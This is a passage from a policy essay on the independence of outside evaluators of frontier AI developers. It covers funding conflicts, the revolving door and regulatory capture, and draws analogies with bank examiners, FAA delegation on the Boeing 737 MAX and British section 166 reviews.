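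The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because those models caused most of the trouble in the Hugging Face intrusion and are the ones outsiders know least about. Transluce will send its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is a real internal check but not a public one.

No published term in any of the five arrangements is known to require that findings be shared with a regulator. Such a requirement could be added fairly easily. Anthropic redacted evidence to keep it from competitors, and that reason does not apply to an agency that can keep the evidence confidential. The AI Office could already use its power over documents to demand an unredacted report if it needed one to check compliance. CAISI could only ask for one. The requirement could cover only finished reports and immediate dangers, so that developers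 stay candid with evaluators.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR does not take cash from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models for research. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. On the same web page, it disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with access to several developers' secrets is an obvious target.

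Donor funding also raises questions about evaluators' independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces links between evaluators, charities and billionaires who have invested in AI companies, and asks whether people would trust the same structure in the oil industry. A shared donor gives the public a reason to want proof that nobody changed a finding, even though it does not show that anyone did.

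Accenture's position is more awkward because it is both Anthropic's partner in evaluation and the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, several times the funding Transformer reports for the EU AI Office. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter published on the day of the announcement, called for evaluators to have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture appears to fail.

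An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers unusually good evidence on how to pay outside evaluators. Factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in which some factories were instead assigned an auditor at random, who was paid a fixed rate from a common pool, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. A pollution reading is much easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI model, but the result supports Anthropic's own view that the company being evaluated should not be the one paying the evaluator.

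### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic has compared METR's team with resident bank examiners, government staff who work full-time on one large bank. The comparison is fair with respect to access, because an evaluator who stays for months, like an examiner, learns whom to ask and notices when an explanation changes.

An outside evaluator like METR lacks a bank examiner's authority. A bank cannot send its examiners home, obstructing them is a crime, and their agency can order the bank to change. In a hostile essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and that METR has about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic. METR said in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight.

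Even examiners with legal powers miss things. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on the "London Whale" trades of 2012 while dozens of examiners were assigned to the bank. A 2009 review that the New York Fed commissioned from David Beim of Columbia University had found its supervisors too deferential to banks. In 2002, the lead federal examiner of Riggs Bank took a job there. A Senate investigation exposed this two years later, and Congress then imposed a one-year ban on senior examiners joining a bank they had recently examined.

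Developers and evaluators could adopt a similar waiting period without a new law. OpenAI's protocols already include one, along with rules on disclosing conflicts. Bank supervisors rotate lead examiners so they don't grow too close to one company. Evaluators could rotate staff this way only if several developers gave them equally deep access.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' own engineers certify parts of a design on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both crashes, faulty readings from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not understand the change.

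A House committee reported in 2020 that about 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did this delegated work, or one for every 33. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of such employees said they had perceived undue pressure. The FAA delegated more of the work as the project went on. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

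Delegation is hard to avoid because no agency can employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. The FAA's failure was no longer knowing enough to choose which parts to check itself. An AI regulator that relied entirely on METR or Accenture would risk the same failure. It needs its own experts to choose the two or three claims in a report that deserve a second test.

The comparison with Boeing is weaker in other respects. METR's staff do not work for Anthropic, so they could lose access over a critical report but not their salaries. In that respect they are in a better position than Boeing's engineers. But the FAA had detailed standards for most of an aircraft, while Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or report. It is much safer to delegate checking a wing against a known standard than deciding whether a new kind of model is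 safe.

### State-approved private verifiers

Some proposals would give private evaluators an official role. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them, with every developer required to buy the services of one. These regulators could pay market salaries and change their methods faster than a legislature can. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, so the idea came partly from the industry it would govern.

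A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, but it stalled. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over harm. This protection could have drawn developers in without compulsion, but it would also have given them a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Banks had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when they chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated the mortgage securities they issued.

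British financial law has a better arrangement. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can require a firm to undergo a review by an outside expert. The firm pays, but the regulator sets the questions, can choose the expert, and receives the report. The Illinois audits lack most of these controls because developers hire their own auditors. Tillipman's plan for CAISI to set the test method and approve assessors is closer to the British model.

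A verifier with a legal right of access would also have less reason to please the developer. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists several conflicts of interest that the AI Evaluator Forum's own standard fails to address, including the hope of future access, pending job offers, recent employment and donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, and will use the standard to describe its own work at OpenAI. It made sense for evaluators to write the first standard because they knew the subject best, but a public body should take it over before a law depends on it.

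### Capture and the need for industry experience

Capture occurs when a regulator's judgement shifts towards the interests of those it regulates, which rarely requires a bribe. An official may hope for a job in the industry, share an office with old colleagues, or hear the industry's explanation more often than any other. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

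The argument for hiring from industry is that an agency without industry experience cannot judge what a developer tells it. A tester who has trained a large model knows which results look too good and which files should exist. The FAA had trouble with MCAS partly because it knew too little about Boeing's design. In frontier AI, almost everyone with experience training large models got it at a handful of companies.

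People also move in both directions. One member of the Carnegie team went to Anthropic and another to California's reporting office, and an adviser to Ziosi and colleagues has joined OpenAI. A strict ban on such moves would also have kept California from hiring its recruit.

Studies disagree about whether the revolving door makes officials more lenient. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that SEC lawyers who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps because toughness advertised their skill. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

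An AI evaluator's position is closer to a patent examiner's than to an SEC lawyer's. The SEC's lawyers mostly went to law firms rather than to the companies they had sued, while an evaluator's most likely next employer is one of the few developers under evaluation. An evaluator would still impress that employer by finding a hidden flaw, but might not by publishing it.

Agencies therefore have reason to hire people from industry and set rules to limit conflicts of interest. These hires should sell their shares, stay away from cases involving their last employer, and report any job offer at once. A waiting period before they join a developer they have assessed is reasonable, but an unpaid year could cost someone $500,000 and would put off good candidates. The agency could pay people during the wait. For ten leavers a year at $200,000 each, this would cost $2 million, which is small compared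 with what the agency would lose by replacing them with people who have never trained a model.

Using several evaluators also helps, as the AI Evaluator Forum's letter recommends. If two evaluators work independently and each has a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw, at least one will find it 84% of the time. If they share training, friends and donors, they may miss the same flaws, and the figure could stay close to 60%. At least one evaluator should therefore come from outside that circle, and a public testing institute is the obvious candidate.
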